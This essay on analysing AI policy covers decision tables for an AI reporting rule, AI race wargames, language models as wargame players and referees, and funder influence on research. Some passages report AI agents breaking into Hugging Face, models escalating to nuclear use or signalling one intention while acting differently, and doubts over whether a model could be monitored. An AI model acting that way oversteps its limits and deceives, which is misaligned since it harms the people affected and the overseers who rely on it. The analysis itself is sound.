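The flexible rule has the smallest maximum regret. A legislator who chooses it will never be more than 30 points worse off than with the best choice. This is attractive when opponents will later ask why Congress didn't act differently. A legislator who cares only about the worst loss would choose the strict rule instead, because its losses never exceed 40, while those of the flexible rule can reach 50.

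Both methods ignore how likely the scenarios are. Let *p* be the probability of fast progress, and split the remaining probability equally between slow and stalled progress. The expected losses are:

- Wait: 90*p* + (40 + 0)(1 − *p*)/2 = 20 + 70*p*
- Flexible rule: 50*p* + (20 + 5)(1 − *p*)/2 = 12.5 + 37.5*p*
- Strict rule: 20*p* + (25 + 40)(1 − *p*)/2 = 32.5 − 12.5*p*

Waiting always does worse than the flexible rule. The strict rule beats the flexible one when 32.5 − 12.5*p* is less than 12.5 + 37.5*p*, which is when *p* is above 40%. Two legislators who put the chance of fast progress at 10% and 35% can stop arguing about it, because both should vote for the flexible rule. If they put it at 35% and 45%, the disagreement is a crux, because they should vote for different rules.

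The 40% threshold depends heavily on the equal split. If the alternative to fast progress is always slow progress, the strict rule is the best choice once *p* exceeds 14%, because it does only slightly worse than the flexible rule when progress is slow. If the alternative is always a stall, *p* has to exceed 54%. So the analyst should also ask experts how likely a stall is. Waiting is the best choice only if they put the probability of a stall above 80% and think fast progress is very unlikely.

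Forecasters can supply these probabilities once the scenarios exist. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute began one project by constructing four scenarios set in 2030, then put forecasting questions to a workshop of about 20 people. Each question drew only five or six answers on average, and the organisers warned that the forecasts should not be taken as fully authoritative. Estimates like these can still show whether a probability is far from the threshold or too close to tell which side it falls on.

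Another weakness of regret is that its result depends on options nobody will choose. Suppose a legislator adds a complete ban on automated AI research, with losses of 5, 60 and 80. The smallest loss under fast progress is now 5 instead of 20, so the flexible rule's largest regret rises to 45, while the strict rule's stays at 40. The ban's own largest regret is 80, so it isn't chosen, but adding it has made the strict rule the winner instead of the flexible one. An analyst who uses regret should therefore fix the list of options before calculating anything, and check whether removing one changes the result.

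The losses also depend on what the analyst counts and for how long. Katzke distinguishes threat models, which describe paths to catastrophe, from theories of victory, which describe paths to avoiding one. A policy can block the most obvious threat without providing lasting safety. For example, a policy that holds the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year looks good in a scenario that ends in 2030, but the chance of a catastrophe over a century is about 63%. It helps to write down the end date and the harms that count before filling in the table.

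Scores can also help analysts improve the options. The flexible rule does badly under fast progress because quarterly reports come too late, as the story about ten-times-faster research showed. If a two-day reporting deadline reduced that loss from 50 to 35 and changed nothing else, the rule's largest regret in the original comparison would fall from 30 to 15. The strict rule would then have the lower expected loss only if fast progress were more than 57% likely.

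## Role-play games and tabletop exercises

To score a policy in a scenario, an analyst has to guess how companies and officials would react to it. In a game, other people make those choices. Suppose a rule gives a company two days to notify officials once AI does more than half of its research. The analyst may have considered only that the company could obey or lie. A player running the company who wants to stay ahead might have staff approve each AI experiment with one click and count it as human work. If the company does send a notice, the player running the government office might receive it during a cyberattack, with ten minutes left to decide whom to call.

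*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan et al., 2025) defines wargames as simulations of conflicts in which participants' decisions influence future events. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) distinguishes three formats. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players say what they would do and why, but their answers don't change what happens next. In a tabletop exercise, players' answers affect what happens next, and a facilitator usually decides how. A full-scale wargame often runs for several days with a team of referees, and can take a year to prepare.

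### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build transformative AI. It grew out of free role-play among researchers in Oxford and Cambridge in 2017, and its designers gave it fixed rules two years later. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power.

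Each turn covers two years, and each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything from a treaty proposal to a bribe, and divides its research effort among projects. Teams choose without knowing what the others are doing and can keep their choices secret. The facilitator then resolves all the choices at once.

Research in the game follows a chart the designers drew up in advance. It has one lane for AI that models language and the world and another for AI that learns by trial and error. Each lane has four levels, the last of which is transformative AI. Advances along the way create "concerns", such as misinformation, which teams can use policy actions to reduce.

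The version that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied has no such chart for policy. The facilitator uses the teams' scores, and often dice, to judge whether an action succeeds. A US government that tries to nationalise a company, for example, has to pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit. A team that deploys transformative AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

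The study covers 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, with 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually with 8 to 12 players. These included four games at AI companies, seven at think tanks or charities and seven on university courses. In at least ten games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance.

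The three facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, describing its main events and rating how strongly 11 themes had featured. They did so for 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, who later led the Delphi study of 24 risks, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. The facilitators then each listed the patterns they remembered, and worked together to sort these patterns into clusters.

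Most claims about what "often" happened therefore rely partly on memory. Even a pattern seen in all 17 recorded games could have occurred in anywhere from 40% to 100% of the 43 games. The facilitators also designed the game, regularly discussed it with one another, and co-wrote the study.

### Races between companies and states

When companies published their research, they almost always raced each other. In most games, governments joined the race by funding or backing their own companies. In a large minority, governments competed directly, which usually required taking over a company or partnering with one. Companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their research effort into capabilities and left safety research until late.

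The end of the race was often more dangerous than the rest of it. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing, because it feared permanent domination by a country with opposing values. Negotiations in the last turn usually failed. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team that was ready to deploy transformative AI delayed because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Some groups agreed to pause before anyone reached that point, and those games tended to go better.

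The facilitators became more worried about a war over AI. They concluded that the best outcomes require years of building trust, followed by treaties with rigorous verification. They also became more willing to accept China winning the race, as long as an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

The evidence for accepting a Chinese victory is weak. Players portrayed the Chinese government as consistent and at least as careful about safety as the American one, but most came from the United States and Europe, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. None of the in-person games took place in China. The games therefore show how Westerners interested in AI expect China to behave.

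### What the players chose and what the rules supplied

| Pattern | What the rules and facilitators supplied | What the players chose |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race and neglect safety | Conditions for winning; research that progresses faster than the designers expected in reality | To put capabilities first and never delay deployment |
| Governments react too late | Two policy actions per two-year turn; concerns that follow from new technology | To deal with current problems, elections and national advantage |
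| Chinese companies act with their government | Easier nationalisation in China | To sit together and plan jointly without instructions to do so |
| US elections disrupt agreements | An election every two turns, which dice help to decide | How a new president treats earlier promises |
| A finish with several winners goes badly | A separate safety roll for each team that deploys | To keep going when a rival is close |

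The slowness of governments is the clearest example of a result that the rules helped to produce. A real government can pass dozens of measures in two years, while a team in the game gets two actions. A company's research has its own allocation and doesn't use up any policy actions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The players' choices also contributed, since some government teams were still working on data governance when companies were close to transformative AI.

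Games with several winners end badly partly because a single unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the ending is good 70% of the time with one deployment, 49% with two and 34% with three. Anyone could calculate this without playing, but playing the game showed that several teams often deploy in the same turn.

In some games with a treaty, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply or defect, and usually at least one defected. This could happen even if each team usually complied. If each of four teams independently complied 80% of the time, at least one would defect in 59% of games. The question itself may also have suggested defection to teams that hadn't considered it.

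No number of such games can establish how likely a war or a broken treaty is in reality. The 43 games shared a set of rules, three facilitators and much the same kind of player, so their results are not independent. Players also behave differently from leaders, because people who give up an afternoon for a game want to do something in it. A game can show that reasonable people, given certain information and goals, will make a particular move, so a single game can disprove officials' assumption that nobody would make it.

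### Replaying with one rule changed

A designer can find out whether a rule drives a result by changing only that rule and playing again. To test the conclusion about slow governments, the designer could give half of the groups two policy actions per turn and the other half four, then count the games in which a government regulates transformative AI before anyone builds it. If the extra actions make no difference, the players' priorities probably explain the slow regulation. Removing the conditions for winning would test whether the losing side attacks out of fear or because the rules give it nothing to gain from second place.

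Each game should have new players, because people who have already seen the ending will play differently. The designer should randomly assign groups to the versions with and without the rule, and have each facilitator run both. Otherwise, a difference between groups or facilitators could look like an effect of the rule.

A few games are rarely enough to show that a rule affects the outcome. Suppose a designer plays each version three times, and all three games with four actions lead to early regulation but none of the others do. If the rule had no effect, all three games with early regulation would still be of the same version one time in ten. With five games of each version, early regulation in four games of one version and none of the other would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Ten games with ten players each would take about 460 hours of the players' time if they lasted as long as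 the average game of Intelligence Rising.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) call a wargame "analytic" if it is built like an experiment, to test a specific hypothesis over many runs. Most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed had too few control games and did not adequately quantify statistical significance.

Simpler checks can catch some problems. A second facilitator can rule on the same list of actions without seeing the first facilitator's rulings, which shows how much the rulings depend on the facilitator. The designer can also keep the players' decisions fixed and simulate the final dice rolls a thousand times. If half of the simulated endings are good and half are catastrophic, the ending that the players saw is weak evidence about their strategy.

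### Running a game on the reporting rule

An analyst should begin by stating the game's purpose in one sentence, such as "find ways a company could obey the reporting rule and still mislead officials". A game can also compare decisions under different conditions or measure them against a standard. Intelligence Rising was meant to explore possible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risk. To raise awareness, its designers made AI progress in the game faster than their median forecasts, though the faster pace later proved more accurate. A game that aims to persuade can be worthwhile, but its results are poor evidence for the view it promotes.

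The game's purpose determines its roles, so this one needs a leading AI company, its closest rival, the office that receives the reports, the White House and a foreign government. Each team should have two or three people, so that they have to argue about their choices aloud and a note-taker can record their reasons. Someone who has measured research inside a company should play the company, and an official should play the office. If there is an election, a new player should take over as president, because even American players of Intelligence Rising struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

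The starting conditions can decide a game's result before the players make any choices. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that design teams tend to choose the worst terrain and the most frightening opponents, so the game leads to war whatever the players do. The analyst should therefore run at least one game in which AI progress has stalled. If the players still produce a crisis, the format probably caused it. Each team's briefing should contain only what that actor would know, so the company sees its true automation figures every quarter and the office sees only what the company reports.

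Before the game, the analyst writes rules for moves that are easy to foresee, such as an audit or a leak by an employee, and sets each move's odds of success. When a player does something unexpected, the facilitator writes down a probability and the reason for it before rolling the dice. A game of eight quarters, at 20 minutes each, takes less than three hours. It is better to play in person, because players of Intelligence Rising were less distracted and more inventive when they shared a room.

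The debrief needs at least half an hour. First, each player silently writes down which decision mattered most, what they wished they had known, and whether they acted as the real organisation would have or just tried to win. Members of the office team also estimate how much of the company's research was done by AI. The facilitator then reveals the true figure and all the secret actions, and the players discuss where the office went wrong and which rules seemed unrealistic.

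The facilitators should write up the game the same day, listing each move, who chose it, the ruling and the odds. The analyst can then report that the company hid its progress in two of three games and explain how, without calling this a 67% chance. A lawyer can check whether the draft law allows each trick, and the analyst can revise the draft and run the game again.

### Companies rehearse the day after

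*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They expected the catastrophe to be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. They assumed that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would try to shut down AI quickly. They also assumed that Congress could lack the expertise to respond, that the economy depended on AI investment, and that people could already download many capable models.

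OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months (between April and October 2027). Much of the preparation involved educating members of Congress, because executives wanted to shape the laws that would follow a disaster.

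Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, argues that journalists and politicians treat tabletop exercises as evidence of the threat being rehearsed. They assume that if serious people are rehearsing for a disaster, one must be coming. Companies can use this fear to promote the policies they prefer. Lawson traces the pattern to the early 1990s, when RAND named a planning method after *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. A 1996 RAND study imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the United States and its allies in the Middle East. Three decades later, with the two countries at war, Lawson judges cyberattacks to have been the least effective of Iran's responses.

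Lawson is right that rehearsals are very weak evidence of danger, because careful companies hold them whether or not an attack is likely. Suppose someone puts the chance of a major attack within a year at 10%, and thinks that companies would rehearse with 95% probability if one were coming and 80% if not. Learning of the exercises should raise their estimate only to about 12%. The exercises do not support the insiders' separate forecast of six to 12 months.

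The exercises can still be useful, as Lawson accepts. A rehearsal can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to shut down a system at night, and fixing that is worthwhile even if an attack is improbable. Incidents outside the exercises also provide evidence of danger. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of customers of South Korean financial firms. Such incidents make preparation reasonable, though they are far less severe than a national blackout.

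Defenders of wargames can also cite the US Navy's years of games between the world wars. *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, credits these games with showing officers that aircraft carriers could fight independently of battleships, which helped the navy at the Battle of Midway in 1942. The example shows a good use for games, although one success doesn't show how often they mislead people, and an advocacy group has reason to choose a flattering one. The navy could test the resulting tactic at sea, whereas a company that rehearses a political revolt mostly gets arguments to use in Congress. Publishing the scenarios, the participants and the faults they found would help outsiders tell whether a game was preparation or lobbying.

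### Language models as players

Games with human players are too expensive to repeat often, but language models can play hundreds. League and Dawson had models play two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. In the first version, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war. In the third, Red also had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

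*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes an earlier simulation in which models could signal one intention publicly and then act differently. According to League and Dawson, 95% of those games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Payne's players had set goals and chose from a menu of moves, whereas League and Dawson's wrote their own.

| | Players write their own moves | Players choose from a menu |
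|---|---|---|
| No set objective | No war (League and Dawson, first two versions) | Not tested |
| Set objective | Nuclear use (League and Dawson, third version) | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games (Payne) |

The third version suggests that models can escalate without a menu of military options. But League and Dawson played each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell whether the objective or the models' training explains the difference from Payne's results. A better test would use the same models and the same crisis, and play each of the four combinations perhaps 50 times. The result would matter for human games too, because Intelligence Rising also gives its teams formal conditions for winning.

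Game designers can easily change one thing at a time when the players are AI models, because they can give each model the same history. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models this way, varying only the language of the prompt. Each model played a country that had already armed its nuclear weapons and faced an opponent that could not retaliate, and it made a single decision, in the tenth round. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) notes that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Its review of earlier work also cites evidence that rewording the prompt, or simply running it again, changes models' decisions. Each version of a game therefore needs many runs and several wordings.

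These experiments with language models may reveal little about people. Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that all five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, but this is evidence about those models rather than about people. In an essay for War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie call it a category error to treat games between models as wargaming, because wargaming is a way of studying how humans think under strategic pressure. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model able to imitate human decisions would capture how strange people are.

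Model players are still useful for testing a game's rules before people play it and, if officials intend to consult an AI adviser in a crisis, for showing how it might behave.

### Language models as referees

The risks grow when a model also decides what happens. Riedl and Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, point out that the language of models then determines both what an actor attempts and what becomes reality in the game. They name five failure modes, which might look like this in a game about the reporting rule:

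| Failure mode | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A senator who already opposed the rule cites "the simulation" as the reason |
| Adjudication opacity | Nobody can find out why the model ruled that officials missed a false report |
| Role collapse | The company, the regulator and the foreign government all start to reason like the same polite assistant |
| Escalation through adjudication | The company asks for more time, and the model describes this as defiance of the government |
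| Failure of strategic imagination | The players suggest only loopholes that people have already written about |

Riedl and Matlin argue that wargames that use language models should not inform planning, military doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a language model acting as referee, the safety case might include a complete log of rulings, comparisons with human referees on the same moves, and repeated runs with different wording. Neither ordinary benchmarks nor the wargames themselves would be enough, because wargames can expose failures but can't prove that none remain. For now, Riedl and Matlin would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions.

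The demand makes sense for any conclusion that depends on trusting the model, such as a claim that the reporting rule would provoke China. It seems too strict for ideas that people can check. If a model playing the company finds a loophole in the draft law, a lawyer can confirm it by reading the clause, however unreliable the model is. Human referees should face some of the same scrutiny, since the facilitators of Intelligence Rising made many rulings on the spot and kept patchy records.

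## How funders, companies and governments shape which questions are asked

An analyst who wants to run a game about the reporting rule needs money, players who know how AI companies work, and freedom to publish the result. Foundations, companies and governments supply these things. They can influence the analysis without asking for a particular conclusion, by shaping the study's topic, the period it covers, the experts it consults, the data it can use, and what the researchers may publish.

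Influence over which questions are asked is hard to spot in a finished study because every number in the study may be correct. If a foundation pays only for research on catastrophe, an official who reads all of it will still learn little about unemployment.

### What Open Philanthropy chose to fund

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, documented its choices in unusual detail. In its 2016 case for making AI risk a major priority, it asked how important and neglected the problem was, and whether funding could help. It chose to focus on misuse of transformative AI and on accidents, in which a powerful system pursues a goal nobody intended. It tentatively ranked unemployment and inequality lower because it expected them to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and get more attention from others.

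These criteria are sensible, but a funder that seeks out problems nobody else funds will end up paying for most of the research on them. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, key funders of the field included the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn until about 2012, and Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk over the following decade. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and $3.75 million to MIRI. In 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to launch CSET, the Georgetown policy centre.

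The supply of researchers also affected which questions got money. Dewey (2017), then the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, explained in a talk that the foundation wanted to build research fields because it could not run experiments on the long-term future, but could at least measure whether a field was growing. Computer science departments already had people with the right skills for technical safety research, so the foundation made large grants to groups led by Stuart Russell in Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. AI strategy did not fit obviously into any academic discipline. Dewey said the foundation was unsure how to build that field, and described its grants there as scattered and experimental.

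A funder's opinions about policy can matter too. In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought that regulating AI then would probably be unhelpful or even harmful. It worried that people paid to study misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it, and so provoke premature laws. It was still interested in funding credible analysis of when governments should intervene, even if the answer was "not for the foreseeable future". An analyst who proposed a study of a reporting law that year could have got a hearing, but the funder would already have doubted the case for such laws.

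### A 20-year test

By 2017, one of the foundation's main tests for a project was whether it would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years. Dewey argued that the foundation could make the biggest difference if transformative AI came that soon.

This test can substantially change what gets funded. Suppose project A does 10 units of good if AGI arrives within 20 years and none otherwise, while project B does 4 units either way. A passes the test more easily, but if the chance of AGI within 20 years is 10%, A's expected benefit is 1 unit and B's is 4.

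The foundation could still be right to choose A if a unit of good matters more when AGI comes early, for example because fewer other people would be prepared. If it matters *w* times as much, A is worth 0.1 × 10*w* = *w*, and B is worth 0.1 × 4*w* + 0.9 × 4 = 0.4*w* + 3.6. A is better only if *w* is above 6. Two funders with the same timelines could support different research because they disagree about *w*, and a survey of their timelines would not reveal that disagreement.

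### The foundation's own reports

Open Philanthropy also employed people to answer strategic questions, and lists the main results in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would match a human brain. That year Ajeya Cotra also estimated how much computing power would be needed to train a transformative system, and when better algorithms, cheaper hardware and bigger budgets would make the training affordable. In 2023 Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them.

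These reports turned vague questions into models that other people could criticise. They also directed attention towards computing power, which is easier to measure than most other things that could determine timelines. Sarma and colleagues cite all three in the RAND review and complain that the field has few independent models. Cotra's report received thoughtful criticism, but nobody systematically tried to reproduce such models, check them for coding errors or test them under other assumptions. The results depend heavily on quantities for which experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

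The foundation also influences studies with other aims. Its definition of transformative AI is now commonly used, and one question in the conditional trees relies on Carlsmith's definition of APS systems. A bank funded the Delphi study of 24 risks, but the study's severity scale drew on a framework from CSET. Saeri and colleagues had good reason to choose the framework, which they considered the best available, but any flaw in it also affects their results.

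This does not mean that the foundation enforces one opinion. It says that it has no institutional view on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagree. Davidson's 2021 report on explosive economic growth links to reviews by economists, including exchanges with sceptics. Still, an analyst who finds the same estimate in three reports should check where each got it, and count them as one source if all three took it from Cotra.

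### Is the community too narrow?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a single approach had come to dominate the study of existential risk. This approach judges a catastrophe largely by the technologically advanced future that humanity would lose, and the people who favour it are not representative of those who would bear the risks. Their objection applies to the last premise of Carlsmith's argument, that losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. A more varied group might have asked what makes a future a catastrophe, and for whom, before giving that premise a probability of 95%.

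Cremer later wrote that the pair had lost collaborators and mentors in disagreements over whether to publish the paper and whether funders would stop supporting them. This doesn't show that any funder threatened them, but researchers may drop a question just because they expect to lose a grant, without the funder knowing.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the AI safety community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other and so sustain the community. In a prize competition, for example, the sponsor picks the question and the judges, and the winners become the next experts.

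Open Philanthropy's supporters can reply that hardly anyone else was funding this work. In 2016 the foundation knew of no similarly large private funder focused on these risks apart from Musk, who had turned to OpenAI, and a year later Dewey had seen few others enter the field. Without the foundation's money, the eight-week argument between sceptics and concerned experts about AI risk would not have happened. The foundation also listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among its reservations. Its staff sought out critics, but a few prominent researchers they expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk.

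The reply is a convincing defence of the spending, but it doesn't address the charge of narrowness, since a generous funder can still miss important questions. The obvious remedy is to add funders with different criteria, not to cut this one's spending. A second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, launched in 2022 but ended that November when its parent company collapsed, leaving its projects in doubt. It also came from the effective altruism community, so it would have made the field less dependent on one donor but might not have added many new questions. Sarma and colleagues suggest bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, who are more likely to question assumptions that the usual experts share.

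Close ties between funders and experts can also create conflicts of interest years later. Dario Amodei, one of the advisers behind the foundation's 2016 estimate of timelines, co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and a reporting rule would now apply to his company. He is therefore an interested party when asked about the rule today, though that is no reason to reject advice he gave before the company existed.

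### Data that only companies have

The best evidence on how far AI has automated AI research is companies' productivity figures, records of code changes and data on research projects. Sarma and colleagues note that all of it is proprietary and most of the public evidence comes from company researchers with incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. Each company may also hesitate to publish its data alone, for fear of helping rivals or attracting regulators. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share the data with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium.

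Outside researchers study what they can measure, such as the length of tasks a released model can complete. Even this could become harder if companies keep their best research systems internal. Among the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 12 mentioned competitive advantage as a reason for companies to do so, and ten mentioned limited computing power. One thought that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. If so, a company would give up a lot by letting customers use that computing power instead.

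A company can also pay for the tests used to measure AI. The research group Epoch AI created one such test, FrontierMath, from very hard mathematics problems. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that the mathematicians who contributed problems were not told. The arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model. Epoch AI later said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that OpenAI had agreed orally not to train models on the problems. It also acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors.

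There is no evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. But readers of the o3 results needed to know that the company had paid for the test and could see most of the answers, and some mathematicians might have refused to contribute or asked for different terms if they had known. A company can also influence a test by choosing which version of a model to enter. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversational style in a public ranking, and it differed substantially from the version Meta released. A reporting rule would be open to both kinds of influence if companies could choose how to measure automation and which systems to include.

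### What company economists may publish

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Its four anonymous sources said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which quotes the report. Futurism's *Closed Book* reports that one of those who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was moving away from real research and towards promoting its employer.

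OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a memo that the company should still discuss hard subjects but should also "build solutions". A company can reasonably want its researchers to work on remedies. But when a study doesn't appear, outsiders can't tell whether the company never started it or finished it and chose not to publish.

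Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that some use of AI harms workers. A study finds harm 80% of the time if the harm is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. If the company publishes everything, a favourable study, meaning one that finds no harm, should make the reader 80% confident that there is none. Suppose instead that the company publishes every favourable study but only a quarter of the unfavourable ones. If there is no harm, 94% of its published studies will be favourable, and if there is harm, 50% will. The same favourable study should then make the reader only 65% confident that there is no harm.

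A public register of studies would restore much of the lost information. If the company had to announce each study at the start and published every favourable one, readers could infer that a study that never appeared was unfavourable. They should then be 80% confident that the harm is real. Anyone who commissions or relies on a company's research can ask for such a register without seeing confidential data.

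Earlier disputes at OpenAI concerned policy research. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team as the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left, and that he was not the first person there to have problems over research they wanted to publish. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

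AI companies are hiring more of the people who could check their claims. Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs between May and July 2026. The professors will produce research for decision-makers in government and business, and some observers worry that corporate backing can distort such work. Anthropic's *Economics* describes a team that publishes data on how people use AI tools and also funds outside research. Such data would be hard to get elsewhere, so refusing all company research would mean losing good evidence. Whether economists can publish without the company's approval and whether critics can get the same data matter more than whether a company backed the research.

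### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and that an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct.

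Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation into its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak recalls being told, only orally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked.

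In a letter published on 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR and denied telling a news site about concerns over whether people could monitor OpenAI's latest model. They feared that the company might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors, and that staff had become afraid to speak up. Balesni wrote separately that he believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

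OpenAI rejected this, saying in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). The company gave no details of the violations and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to protect confidential information, and people who break its rules may sincerely believe they are serving the public. But vague rules could also be a pretext for removing critics. OpenAI could help settle this by letting an independent person read the evidence and publish a short finding.

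The dismissals affect other researchers regardless of who is right. An OpenAI employee invited to an interview about automated research now has to guess which remarks could get them fired. Some will decline, and those who accept may be more cautious, or unusually loyal or angry. Field and colleagues held their interviews in 2025, before the dismissals. If someone repeated them now and company researchers sounded less worried, that could reflect fear as well as a change of opinion. An interviewer can at least ask people who decline whether their employer's rules were the reason.

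### What universities and governments leave out

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, closed in April 2024. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute attributed the closure to growing administrative difficulties. Open Philanthropy had been among its funders, but outside funding cannot keep an institute open if the university won't let it hire. Research on AI strategy has no academic department of its own, so it depends on the host department's willingness to keep it.

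Governments can change which questions an institute studies by changing its instructions. The British and US governments both did this in 2025, and neither did so because a study had shown that the risks it set aside were harmless. In February, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems as well as American ones.

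Such institutes can produce good evidence on whether a model would help someone make a weapon. They don't automatically study whether officials could use a report on automated research, so a legislator who wants to know that may have to commission a separate study.

Public debate can narrow the questions further. If everyone argues about whether superintelligence is coming, few people ask how courts, schools and regulators should change in either case. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming it will lead to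 superintelligence.

Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Open Philanthropy used neglect as a criterion in 2016 and chose misuse and accidents. Both judgements could be right for their time, because a funder that builds up a neglected field makes it less neglected. That can weaken the case for further grants in the field, so funders should repeat the comparison every few years.

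### Three disclosures compared

Disclosure statements can help readers to find possible influence, but they vary in what they cover.

| | Delphi study (Saeri and colleagues) | Interviews (Field and colleagues) | RAND review (Sarma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder or affiliation | Funded by Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Affiliated with MATS, an AI safety training programme in Berkeley | Funded by RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts and grants |
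| Stated role | The bank reviewed the design, but did not influence data collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting | Contacts made through MATS helped with recruitment | Donors and clients have no influence over findings or recommendations |
| Use of AI | Helped to summarise experts' comments, write analysis code and edit | Transcribed interviews; sorted participants' positions for charts | Wrote most of the first draft |

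The bank's review of the design deserves more attention than the reassurance about the analysis, because the design determines which risks appear, what counts as a catastrophe and how far ahead the experts look. A bank also has an interest in how a study treats finance, which the panel rated as one of the most exposed sectors. Nothing suggests that the bank made the study worse, and it may have improved it. Publishing the bank's comments and the changes that followed would let readers judge its influence.

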